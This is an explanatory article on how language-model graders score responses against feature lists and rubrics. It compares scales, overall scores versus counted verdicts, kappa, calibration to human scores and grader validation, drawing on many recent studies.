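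Deng and colleagues also graded each answer ten times and accepted a label only if enough of the runs agreed. At the strictest setting, the model labelled 85.6 per cent of the answers when choosing between two labels, but only 54 per cent when choosing among five, with an accuracy of 64.1 per cent. Repeating the grading can identify doubtful verdicts, but many verdicts that the runs agree on are still wrong.

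*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compares true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with whole-number scores from 0 to 10. It uses the verdicts to train two small language models on medical and scientific questions. In this kind of training, a model writes several responses to a question and learns from the differences between their scores, so it learns nothing if all the scores are equal.

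The 0–10 verdicts produced fewer ties in all eight settings, and training with them gave better models in 10 of 16 comparisons. This advantage depended on the grader, appearing in seven of eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B but only three of eight with the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B. None of the differences exceeded about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and several were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

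This is consistent with the finding that partial credit doesn't discriminate better, because finer verdicts can break ties incorrectly. They were no more accurate overall. By the study's measure, accuracy rose in three of four settings with the smaller grader and fell in all four with GPT-OSS-20B, the grader whose finer verdicts trained better models.

The accuracy figures are hard to compare across the two scales. Both measure agreement with the verdicts of three stronger models, not people. A true-or-false verdict is either right or wrong, but a 0–10 verdict that is one point off still counts as 0.9 agreement, so a grader that gave everything a 5 could never score below 0.5. This partial credit also makes the 0–10 verdicts look more stable when the grader repeats them.

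Ten-point verdicts have some support for use in training if the grader is good enough. They are harder to defend in a published score, because someone would have to explain why a response earned 6 for F1 and not 7. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that people and models usually agreed best when they scored whole answers on a 0–5 scale, but this doesn't establish how finely to grade a single feature.

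### How models use the middle grades

Early studies found that model graders handled partial credit differently from people. *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (Borges, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's grades with those of teaching staff at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, on answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The scale had four grades, worth 1, 0.66, 0.33 and 0. GPT-4 rated 74 per cent of the answers that the staff called incorrect as "mostly incorrect", which gave them 0.33 instead of zero.

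GPT-4's average grade was only 2.75 per cent higher than the staff's. It agreed with the staff on 61 per cent of the answers they considered correct, so marks lost on good answers offset marks gained on bad ones. Within individual courses, the two averages differed by a mean of 8.5 per cent and a maximum of 26 per cent.

GPT-4o also sometimes gave too little partial credit. Caraeni, Scarlatos and Lan (2025), in *Evaluating GPT-4 at Grading Handwritten Solutions in Math Exams*, had it grade 18 students' solutions from a probability exam. The course's graders had given an average score of 0.90 out of 1. GPT-4o's average was 0.98 when it saw only the solution and 0.85 when it also saw the correct answer, because it rarely gave as much credit for partly correct work as people did. Adding the rubric, which specified that credit, brought the average to 0.88. The sample is small, and one person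 graded each question, but the result fits the general point that graders need more than a correct answer to decide how much credit partly correct work should get.

Both studies used models that are several generations old. *MAGIC* (2025) tested a small open model, Gemma 3 12B, and again found that its scores bunched near the middle of the range, whereas people used the full range.

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), the largest recent test, covers 570 students' answers to a computer vision exam, each marked by two people. The best of 171 combinations of model and prompt had an average error of 1.64 marks out of 35, while the two people differed by 2.61. Choosing the best of so many results makes the models look somewhat better than they are, but it shows that a current model can award marks on a long exam about as well as a person.

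In the same test, a short preamble telling the grader to be strict pushed 14 of 17 open-weight models to an average error of at least 8 marks, and three of them stopped grading altogether. Two sentences about withholding credit caused these failures, not the preamble's stern tone. One of the sentences, "never give partial credit", was enough on its own to make two of three models stop grading.

On an exam worth 35 marks, that sentence could mean that each point is all or nothing, or that an answer with any fault gets no marks. In the nurse case, C scores 50 under the first reading and 0 under the second. A rubric that allows no half credit should state this for each feature, for example "credit F1 only if the response says that the dose was double", and state separately that the credited features add up.

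## Scores from 0 to 100 and from 1 to 4

The feature list determines how many of the scores from 0 to 100 a grader has reason to use. With four equally weighted features and yes-or-no verdicts, a response can score only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100. Response C scores 50. If a grader gives it 62, the other 12 points can't have come from the count. The grader may have liked the point about the antidote, or may have picked a number to match a general impression of C. Half credit would allow a score of 62.5, but then the grader should be able to say which feature C half covers.

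A longer list gives finer scores and makes each grading mistake matter less. On a 20-feature list, each verdict is worth only 5 points. Mistakes affect bands from 1 to 4 less evenly. On the nurse list, wrongly crediting a response with a second feature raises it from band 2 to band 3, but wrongly crediting it with a third leaves it in band 3.

### Ordinal and interval scales

An ordinal scale only puts things in order, while on an interval scale equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in the thing measured. Coverage with equal weights is an interval scale for the share of the list that a response identifies, because every feature adds the same amount. The four bands are ordinal. With ten features, band 2 runs from one feature to four and band 3 from five to nine, so two responses in neighbouring bands may differ by anywhere from one to eight features.

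Averaging ordinal scores can reverse a ranking. Suppose models X and Y each answer three questions, and each question has ten features.

| Model | Bands | Mean band | Possible coverages | Mean coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 10, 10, 10 | 10 |
| Y | 1, 1, 3 | 1.67 | 0, 0, 60 | 20 |

X has the higher mean band, although Y identified twice as many features. Someone who has only the bands can't tell which model covered more, because the same bands would result from a mean coverage anywhere from 10 to 40 for X and from about 17 to 30 for Y.

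The median, or middle score, depends only on the order of the scores. X's median band is 2 and Y's is 1, which matches their median coverages of 10 and 0. But the median doesn't reflect Y's one good answer, and on a large benchmark many models would share a median band.

In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) had language models score how evasive or slanted chatbots' answers were on sensitive topics, and used medians to summarize the scores. They argue that a mean is inappropriate because the distances between verbal labels aren't equal. But they also subtract the other chatbots' median score from the score of the one under audit, which treats differences between labels as meaningful, and they report means when tracking a trend during training. It is hard to keep an analysis strictly ordinal, and for bands it is simpler to publish the share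 of responses in each one. The report would then show that X has all its responses in band 2, while Y has two-thirds in band 1 and a third in band 3.

### Stretching 1–4 to 0–100

The usual conversion is (score − 1) ÷ 3 × 100, which turns the four bands into 0, 33, 67 and 100. The table compares these values with the coverage that produced each band in the nurse case.

| Response | Coverage | Band | Converted score |
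|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 4 | 100 |
| One that states three features | 75 | 3 | 67 |
| C | 50 | 3 | 67 |
| B | 25 | 2 | 33 |
| A blank page | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Two features and three fall in the same band, so converting the band to a score from 0 to 100 can't recover the difference. The conversion also assumes that the bands are equally far apart. For models X and Y, the converted means are 33 and 22, so the ranking is still reversed, but the numbers now look like measurements. Dividing the band by 4 to get a percentage is worse, because a blank page then scores 25.

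Converting coverage to bands loses detail but requires no assumptions if the developers fix the boundaries beforehand. They should therefore store the verdicts and calculate bands from them when a reader wants them. If only the bands were kept, each should be converted to a range of coverage scores, such as 10 to 40 for band 2 on a ten-feature list.

### Agreement on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100

When a grader gives one number to a whole answer, you can't choose the scale by arithmetic. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, a January 2026 study, twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items on three scales. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek v3.2 and Mistral 7B. Each student scored every item on every scale, with about a week or more between sessions on the same material.

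All the raters could give fractional scores, such as 3.7 on the 0–5 scale, so the study compares ranges of numbers and gives little evidence about how many separate grades a scale should have.

The researchers compared the models' average score for each item with the students' average. Their measure, the intraclass correlation, is 1 when two sets of scores are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls when one set is consistently higher than the other.

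| Scale | Agreement between models and people | Average gap, as a percentage of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5 |

The 0–5 scale did best, 0–100 came second and 0–10 came last, so coarser scales weren't consistently better. The differences were also small, since moving from the worst scale to the best narrowed the average gap by about one point in a hundred.

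The dip at 0–10 may be partly due to the particular raters. Agreement with the models fell from 0.839 on the 0–5 scale to 0.751 on the 0–10 scale among the six men, but only from 0.831 to 0.805 among the six women. The researchers also reran two of the models at four levels of randomness. The 0–5 scale came first or tied for first in six of these eight runs, but the 0–10 scale came last in only five.

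The results differed much more between tasks than between scales. The last column below shows how closely each model's 0–5 scores matched its own 0–100 scores after rescaling, averaged over the six models.

| Task | People and models, 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 | Same model, 0–5 and 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Toxicity of a text | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
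| Choices in moral dilemmas | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Truthfulness of an answer | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Quality of a summary | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Answers to open-ended requests | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.75 |

The 0–5 scale does best on four of the six tasks. Each comparison with people uses only 25 items, so the result on any single task could be due to chance. The prompt printed for the moral dilemmas specifies a score from 0 to 100 before it gives the range under test. If the graders received it in that form, they had conflicting instructions.

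The last column is more reliable because it uses the full collections, 5,497 items in all. Models score sentence similarity almost identically on both scales, but their scores for summaries and open-ended answers shift noticeably. Mistral, the smallest model, shifted most on open-ended answers, with an agreement of only 0.48 across the three scales, while Llama reached 0.87. Some of these shifts would probably have occurred even if the models had used the same scale twice, because they ran with random sampling turned on.

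None of the raters had a list of features. The study supports a mild preference for 0–5 when a grader gives an overall score. It doesn't directly apply to a percentage that software calculates from separate verdicts.

### Favourite numbers

In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how far individual scores move when only the range changes. GPT-5-mini scored the same 2,284 answers on thirteen ranges, including some unusual ones. By their counts, after rescaling, about 11 per cent of the scores differed by more than 10 points between the 0–5 and 0–100 ranges, and about 4 per cent differed by more than 20. Rounding to whole numbers on the 0–5 scale can account for at most 10 points, so the model also judged some answers differently.

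Over half of these shifts came from a benchmark that checks whether an answer follows explicit instructions, where 24 per cent of the scores moved by more than 10 points. Such answers resemble responses with several features to cover, so the result is a reason not to ask a grader to combine several requirements into one score.

One cause seems to be that GPT-5-mini favoured a round number near the top of an unusual range over the maximum. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 58.5 per cent of the answers a score of 7.0, which rescales to 80 out of 100. On 0–5, it gave 78.9 per cent of them the maximum. Stronger graders generally handled unusual ranges better, and the maximum on 0–100 is a round number, but a rescaled score of 80 on any range may reflect a habit of choosing certain numbers as much as a judgment of the answer.

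Scores also cluster near the same values on ordinary scales. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), graders often gave the better of two responses more than 8 out of 10 and the worse one only slightly less. On a 1–5 scale, Llama 70B scored the better response higher in 50.1 per cent of pairs. It gave both responses the same score in more than two-fifths of pairs, and counting these ties as correct raised the figure to 92.6 per cent.

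Models' scores for school essays bunch in the middle of the scale. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 American essays from 1 to 6. About 97 per cent of the models' scores were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85 per cent of people's scores. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that people had given a 6, and 2.15 to essays that people had given a 1. An average over all the essays can hide this compression because the errors at the two ends cancel out. Kimi-K2.6's average was only 0.01 points below people's, but it compressed the scale like the other models.

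Part of this apparent compression is ordinary disagreement between raters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that when the human score for an essay rose by one point, model graders' scores rose by 0.29 to 0.44. When one human rater's score rose by one point, another's rose by about 0.50, so human scores would also look compressed by this test, though less so.

### Describing the levels and showing examples

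One remedy is to describe what earns each score. Kim and colleagues tried a minimal version, telling the grader to give the stated maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer. On mathematics questions, this reduced the share of scores that differed by more than 10 points between the 6.2–7.2 and 0–5 ranges from 64.8 to 3.2 per cent. On a set of challenging open-ended prompts, the share fell only from 97.1 to 71.6 per cent, perhaps because "excellent" is harder to recognise than "correct".

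Scoring by written descriptions relies on words being able to distinguish neighbouring levels. The Thai bar exam's regulation names several levels of reasoning, including "acceptable" and "good", without describing the difference. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, three examiners agreed well on ten answers to two of the questions, with an alpha (read like kappa) of 0.75. On five answers to the third question, alpha was −0.34. The regulation doesn't specify which level to give an answer that reaches the correct conclusion but omits a decisive section of the law.

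Writing good descriptions can take several attempts. *LegalScope* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning, began with a checklist that gave too many answers top scores. A stricter version fixed that but deducted too much for ordinary omissions. The final version kept a high standard for a score of 4 and gave limited credit for sound analysis that cited no legal authority. To revise a rubric this way, developers need to know roughly how the scores should be spread. Without human scores for comparison, many top scores could mean either that the rubric is lenient or that the answers are good.

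The prompt can also give the grader scored examples. In the nurse case, it could include A at 100, C at 50 and B at 25, with the verdicts that produced each score. Examples at the low, middle and high points of the scale encourage the grader to use the whole range. They help only if their scores are right and they resemble the responses the grader will score.

Developers who adjust a prompt to fit scored examples need other responses to test it on. For *Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026), a program coordinator scored about three applicants' statements at each of three levels, and the team revised the prompt until the model reproduced those scores. This match is weak evidence that the model would score new applicants as the coordinator would.

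It also matters who scored the examples. The method in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) shows the grader a high-scoring example, a low-scoring one or both. The grading model itself scores these examples. They may make the grader more consistent from one question to the next, but they can't correct a grader that is too generous, because their scores will be too high as well.

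### Averaging and fitting to human scores

Averaging repeated gradings reduces random variation. If a grader gives C 40, 50 and 60 on three attempts, the average is 50, which is C's correct score. If it gives 60, 70 and 80, the average is 70, which is 20 points too high. The method assumes that errors fall evenly on both sides of the correct score.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested that assumption with 12 model graders and 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English. One or two gradings per essay were enough to make a model's scores highly reproducible. But on the Portuguese essays the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, and more repetitions can't close that gap. Combining different models doesn't prevent bunching either, if their scores all bunch in the same place. Rangel and Davalos found that the median score of their three best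 models agreed with people no better than the best model alone.

Fitting corrects consistent errors. People score a sample of responses, and software uses that sample to fit a conversion from the model's scores to human scores. It then applies the conversion to the rest. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-scored essays were enough to correct most of the error that fitting could correct. In the worst case, the rate of false fails at a pass mark dropped from 56 to 10 per cent. Fitting removed differences in severity, but not a model's disagreements with people about particular essays.

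The conversion can go out of date when a company updates its model. All five version changes that Sunkavalli examined shifted the scores, one by 133 points out of 1,000. Regrading the same 20 essays after each change would have caught four of the five shifts.

Fitting can also reproduce the human raters' habits. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to learn cut-points, the values that separate one grade from the next. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

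| Basis of the fitted score | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.538 |
| Average of the three best models | 0.621 |
| Essay length alone | 0.688 |
| Three best models and essay length | 0.758 |

The last figure is about as high as the agreement between two people, 0.745. But predicting raters' scores with a formula that rewards length doesn't show that those scores are right, and students who learned of the formula could raise their scores by padding their answers. The formula may also work less well for new questions. When the researchers fitted it on six essay topics and tested it on a seventh, agreement averaged 0.74 and was at least 0.70 on five of the seven.

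*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines fitting with separate verdicts. The system uses one fixed checklist for the whole task, and the grader marks each item 0, 1 or 2 and cites evidence from the text. Software then fits the results to 200 human-scored examples. On school essays, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.71 with this method and 0.44 when it gave one overall score. That comparison favours the new system because the overall scores weren't fitted. Hong and colleagues also tested the other methods with the same fitting and concluded that it explains only part of the gain.

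Fitting a coverage score to overall human scores can change what the score means. Suppose people would give C 70 because they value the antidote. A fitted score might then rise to 70, but it would no longer mean that C identified half the features. Developers who want to keep that meaning should compare the grader's individual verdicts with people's and correct the rubric where they differ.

### Different measures on the same scale

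Some benchmarks collect both a yes-or-no verdict and a graded score. *HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 581 questions about the files on a person's computer. GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct one, judged whether it was right, and rated its quality from 0 to 5. The reported accuracy is the share of answers judged right. The best agent reached 62.8 per cent on factual questions and 48.3 per cent on questions about the user's habits and preferences.

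The figure of 48.3 per cent means that just under half the answers passed, though a reader could easily take it to mean that the average answer was about half right. If the nurse question required all four features for a yes, Response C and a blank page would both fail, although their coverage scores are 50 and 0, respectively. Collecting both pass rates and coverage scores lets developers separate near misses from empty answers, as long as they publish both.

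*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows graded and pass-or-fail results on one 0–100 scale. Three models completed 259 spreadsheet tasks. A model grader scored each result from 0 to 4, and the researchers multiplied that score by 25. The benchmark's own program compared cells and gave each result 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, which the researchers multiplied by 100. They warn that a score of 85 from the grader means 85 per cent of the maximum grade, not success on 85 per cent of tasks.

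The program gave all three models the same outcome on 225 tasks, while the graded scores differed by at least 12.5 points between the best and worst model on about 44 per cent of tasks. The program failed 42.6 per cent of the results in which at least 95 per cent of the target cells were right, whereas the grader, using the researchers' improved rubrics, failed only 2.4 per cent.

However, finer scores weren't automatically better. A simpler rubric separated the models about as often but passed more of the wrong results, 42.6 per cent compared with 29.5 per cent. Hasanbeig and colleagues consider separating models useful only when the differences in score reflect differences in correctness.

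### When to use each scale

A 0–100 score works well when software calculates coverage from a separate verdict on each feature, especially if the developers want to average over many questions. They should report the number of features with the score, because 50 could mean two out of four or ten out of twenty. Asking a grader for the percentage directly is harder to justify, since the grader can choose a number that no set of verdicts would give.

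Bands from 1 to 4 work better when someone has to act on a single response and each band has a practical meaning, such as that a student should revise an answer or start again. They also suit people who grade by hand without a detailed list, if the rubric describes every level. When comparing models, reporting the share of responses in each band is safer than reporting the mean band.

If a model has to give one overall score without a feature list, 0–5 is a reasonable default scale. It is only slightly better than 0–100, so a benchmark that already uses 0–100 has little reason to switch and lose comparability with its earlier results.

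## One overall score or a count of separate verdicts

To give an overall score, a grader reads the question, the whole rubric and the response, and returns one number. Response C might get 60 this way. To count separate verdicts, the grader answers yes or no for one feature at a time, and software adds up the verdicts. Response C gets 50 with this method.

Counting takes fewer requests if the grader reads the whole list at once and returns a separate verdict on each feature. For 100 responses to the nurse question, this takes 100 requests, the same as overall scoring, while judging each feature alone takes 400.

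### What counting gains and loses

If C's author disputes a score of 50, the grader can point to the two features it didn't find, whereas an overall score of 60 gives the author nothing to check. *AutoSCORE*, by Wang, Ding and colleagues, gives an example from a school science test that asked which plastic stretched the most and how to improve the experiment. One student named sample B and suggested stating the kind of plastic and the weight on each clamp. The grading model listed what it had found, a valid conclusion and one improvement (the weight), and then gave 2 marks out of 3. A teacher who reads that list can see that the suggestion about the kind of plastic earned no marks and decide whether it should have.

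Counting also stops the grader from skipping a feature. Wang and colleagues argue that a model given the rubric, question and response all at once may overlook some criteria and give others too much weight. Separate requests may also limit halo effects, in which a good first impression makes a grader generous about everything else. An expert can also check each verdict, find the feature that causes the most mistakes and reword it.

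The main drawback of judging each feature alone is that the grader doesn't see the rest of the rubric. *Autorubric* reports a test in which Gemini 3 Flash graded college chemistry answers one criterion at a time. One criterion, worth about two points, was for fully explaining a relationship between two kinds of energy, and another, worth about one, was for partly explaining it. On the second criterion, the model matched the human verdict for only 5 of 32 answers, mostly because it gave credit that people had withheld. The human graders probably treated the two criteria as alternatives and gave the lower mark only to students who had missed the higher one. A grader that sees only the words "partially explains" has no reason to withhold credit from a full explanation.

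Counting verdicts can also repeat one bias many times. A grader that infers too much from a response may do so on every feature, and errors in the same direction don't cancel when the verdicts are added up.

Finally, the cost grows with the number of criteria. *Autorubric* describes grading reports from three AI research systems on 65 questions, with an average of 14.3 criteria per question and a separate request for each criterion. The grading cost about $112 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $18 with Gemini 3 Flash.

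### How false credit changes a count

Suppose a grader never misses a feature that is present but wrongly credits one absent feature in ten. If c is the true coverage on the 0–100 scale, the average reported score is c + 0.1 × (100 − c). The table shows the effect on a list of 20 equally weighted features.

| True coverage | Absent features | Wrongly credited, on average | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
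| 0 | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| 20 | 16 | 1.6 | 28 |
| 50 | 10 | 1 | 55 |
| 80 | 4 | 0.4 | 82 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

When a grader credits absent features by mistake, a weak response gains more than a strong one because it has more absent features. A response that should score 20 gains 8 points and one that should score 80 gains only 2, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 to 54, though their order stays the same on average.

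If the grader also misses one in ten of the features that are present, the scores of 20 and 80 become 26 and 74. Developers who know both error rates can reverse the calculation to correct an average score, if the rates are the same for weak and strong responses.

### The RAND comparison

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues at the research institute RAND, 2026) compared overall scoring with counting on two sets of expert-graded material. The first set had 48 answers to biology questions, each with its own list of 1 to 22 items. Three biologists with doctorates graded every answer, and the researchers took the average of their grades as the correct score. The second set had 70 logs of AI agents attempting multi-step tasks, each scored from 0 to 6 by one expert. For counting, the model scored each item 0 or 1 in a separate request.

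The researchers measured error as normalized mean absolute error. For each answer, they took the difference between the model's score and the experts' score, ignored its sign and divided it by the width of the scale, then averaged the results. If experts give Responses A, B and C scores of 100, 25 and 50, and the model gives them 100, 40 and 45, the differences are 0, 15 and 5. These average 6.7 points, which is an error of 0.067 on a 100-point scale. The measure doesn't show whether the model is too generous or too harsh.

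| Grader | Biology, overall score | Biology, count | Agent logs, overall score | Agent logs, count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |

On the biology answers, counting helped the three small models and slightly hurt the two large ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell by about 0.11 on a 0-to-1 scale, while GPT-4.1's rose by 0.024. Counting also made the choice of grader matter much less. The five models' errors ranged from 0.120 to 0.263 with overall scores, but only from 0.136 to 0.155 with counts. A small model may struggle to assess 20 items at once but do well enough with one at a time.

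With only 48 answers, most of these differences are uncertain. GPT-4.1's 95 per cent intervals overlap heavily, at 0.086 to 0.163 for the overall score and 0.096 to 0.201 for the count. Haiku's two intervals barely overlap, so its improvement is more convincing. Comparing the two errors answer by answer would be a better test than comparing intervals, because both methods graded the same answers.

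On the agent logs, overall scoring did better for all five models. These logs can run to tens of thousands of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and later steps in a task often depend on earlier ones. That might make items harder to judge separately, but the study didn't test this.

Dev and colleagues recommend overall scoring by default, and suggest trying counts with small models or long lists. Their headline result, a fall in error of 9 to 25 points, compares overall scores from the main models with overall scores from weaker graders, so it doesn't support choosing an overall score over a count. They also found that counting errors fell as the biology lists got longer, but this is partly because each mistake matters less on a longer list. There was also only one question at each length from 17 items up.

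All five models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Mistral 7B, also an old model, wrote all the biology answers. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the best method depends on the grader than that either method works better with current models.

### Tests with newer graders

Several newer studies test part of RAND's comparison, but none repeats it exactly. Nagl describes a study of four US law-school exams in which GPT-5, given the professor's rubric, closely tracked the professor's grades. Scoring each rubric element separately did not improve the match, which fits the RAND result for large models. Wang and colleagues found that listing the relevant parts of an answer before scoring it usually improved accuracy. The relative gains were especially large for smaller models, though the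 graders in the study were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same checks either as a list of yes-or-no items or as one paragraph to read as a whole. On security reports with six hand-written checks each, the model passed 95.8 per cent of the correct reports with the list and 97.9 per cent with the paragraph. On a set of summaries and answers to questions, with ten general checks about faithfulness to the source, it passed 41 per cent of the faithful responses with the list and 75 per cent with the paragraph.

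In the second result, a response had to pass every check on the list. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5 per cent of good responses, and the errors are independent, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, of good responses pass all ten. The same errors would lower a good response's coverage score by 5 points on average. So the drop is mainly evidence against requiring every feature, rather than against using separate verdicts.

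In the security task, the content of the checks mattered far more than their format. When a model wrote the checks, it added requirements that weren't in the task, and only 4 to 8 per cent of the correct reports passed, whatever the format.

In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that models judged whether a response had followed an instruction more accurately when they considered one criterion at a time than when they checked the whole list at once. The models still made many mistakes on the hard cases, where other models had repeatedly disagreed. On a measure where guessing gives 50 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0, GPT-5.1 72.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 55.7. An older model, o3, scored highest at 84.8, but it had an advantage because it was one of the two models that set the labels for those cases.

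*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports a similar comparison with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, using 5,003 human-labelled verdicts. The study's main conclusions were the same whether the models were given one criterion at a time or the whole rubric. Giving them the whole rubric cut the cost by almost half for Luna and Gemini, and by about a fifth for DeepSeek. This suggests that current models lose little by judging several features in one request, although the study mainly tested whether cheaper classifiers could replace them.

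Counting separate verdicts is the better default for a coverage score, because an overall score doesn't show which features it credits, even when it is as close to the experts' total as the count is. Developers can save money by asking for all the verdicts in one request, after checking on a sample that they match verdicts collected one at a time. An overall score is reasonable when a strong grader marks complete answers and nobody needs to know which points were missing.

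### Agreement and kappa

Two capable graders can disagree on many separate verdicts. In *Autorubric*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each judged research reports from three systems against 931 criteria in early 2026, giving 2,793 pairs of verdicts. The two graders agreed on 78.5 per cent of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.53.

Kappa adjusts for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance,

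κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ).

Suppose one grader says yes 60 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent. If they gave these verdicts at random, they would both say yes on 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 per cent of the criteria and both say no on 0.4 × 0.3 = 12 per cent. Chance agreement would be 54 per cent, about the level implied by the figures for Sonnet and Flash. With observed agreement of 78.5 per cent, their kappa is (0.785 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54), or 0.53, which is a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

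Raw agreement is most misleading when nearly all the verdicts are the same. One criterion in the chemistry test was whether students had said that elements combine to form compounds. Gemini 3 Flash matched the human verdict on 27 of 29 answers, or 93 per cent, but kappa was 0. A grader that said yes to every answer without reading it would get the same result if two students had left the point out.

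Kappa can also make a good grader look poor on such a criterion. If two graders agree on 94 of 100 verdicts and each says yes 50 times, kappa is 0.88. If each says yes 95 times, the same level of agreement gives a kappa of 0.37, because the graders would agree about 90 per cent of the time by chance. Developers should therefore publish how often each grader said yes along with the kappa.

For Sonnet and Flash, agreement varied with the importance of the criterion and the system that wrote the report.

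| Verdicts compared | Raw agreement (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Least important criteria (weight 1) | 74.2 | 0.48 |
| Supporting criteria (weight 2) | 80.9 | 0.57 |
| Core criteria (weight 3) | 80.8 | 0.53 |
| Gemini DeepResearch, the highest-scoring system | 75.4 | 0.40 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 77.2 | 0.50 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch, the lowest-scoring system | 82.9 | 0.65 |

The graders agreed least on reports from Gemini, the strongest system. Kappa was lower partly because Gemini's reports met more criteria, which raises chance agreement, but raw agreement was lower too. This may be because a strong report more often comes close to covering a point, so the grader must decide whether it said enough, whereas it is easy to see when a weak report omits the point entirely.

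In 452 of the 600 disagreements, Flash gave credit and Sonnet didn't. Under the constant error rate assumed in the table on false credit, the weakest system would have gained most from Flash's extra credit, but the opposite happened.

| System | Coverage, Sonnet 4.5 | Coverage, Gemini 3 Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 69.2 | 81.0 | 11.8 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 62.0 | 77.1 | 15.1 |
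| Grok3 DeepSearch | 57.9 | 61.8 | 3.9 |

Flash awarded almost 40 per cent of the points that Sonnet had withheld from the top two systems, but only 9 per cent of those withheld from Grok3. Grok3's reports were the shortest, so they may have contained fewer passages that a generous grader could count. Nobody checked which model was right, but the result shows that a single correction for generosity can fail, because the error rate may depend on the response.

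Both graders ranked the three systems in the same order overall, but they agreed on the full order for only 15 of the 65 individual questions, not much more than the 11 or so expected by chance. Averaging over many questions can produce a stable ranking even when the separate verdicts are too unreliable to use as feedback on one report.

### How to validate a grader

A grader can give the right total even when some of its verdicts are wrong. If it credits Response C with F1 and F3 where an expert credits F1 and F4, both give C 50, but the grader is wrong on two of the four features. Totals hide more of these errors when the list is longer. Baumartz and colleagues found that summing the scores for separate criteria smoothed out differences in performance, and they recommend checking a grader on every task and criterion before using it. In one run of the chemistry test, for example, the model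 got 81 per cent of all its verdicts right but only 5 of 32 on one criterion.

For each feature, developers should report how often the grader credits it when experts say it is present and how often when they say it is absent. A single accuracy figure can hide a serious problem with either rate. Asgari and colleagues had a rubric that caught 98.6 per cent of flawed reports but passed only 5.6 per cent of correct ones. Its accuracy would be 89 per cent on a test set in which nine in ten reports were flawed, but 52 per cent on a balanced set. Similarly, a grader that credits almost nothing will look accurate if nearly all the test responses are poor.

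The experts should grade independently, so that the grader's agreement with them can be compared with their agreement with each other. In *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts scored model responses to 50 tasks, at a total cost of about $221. The main grader, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with them on 79.4 per cent of the items on average, with a kappa of 0.59. If the experts' kappa with each other were 0.60, the grader would be about as consistent with them as another expert, but if it were 0.85, the grader would be much less consistent than that.

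This comparison has to be like for like. A majority verdict from three experts is usually more reliable than one expert's verdict, so a grader compared with the majority faces an easier test than experts compared with each other. Developers can instead compare the grader with each expert in turn, or leave out one expert at a time and compare both that expert and the grader with the rest. If the experts rarely agree on a feature, it probably needs rewording before the grader can be fairly judged on it.

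A second language model cannot replace the experts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* includes Jev, a cheap classifier that returns probabilities without explanations. The researchers selected Jev's most confident errors on criteria with several levels. Luna, Gemini and DeepSeek gave the same wrong answer in 96 per cent of their verdicts on these cases. Independent mistakes would have matched about half the time, so agreement among several models may reflect a shared mistake.

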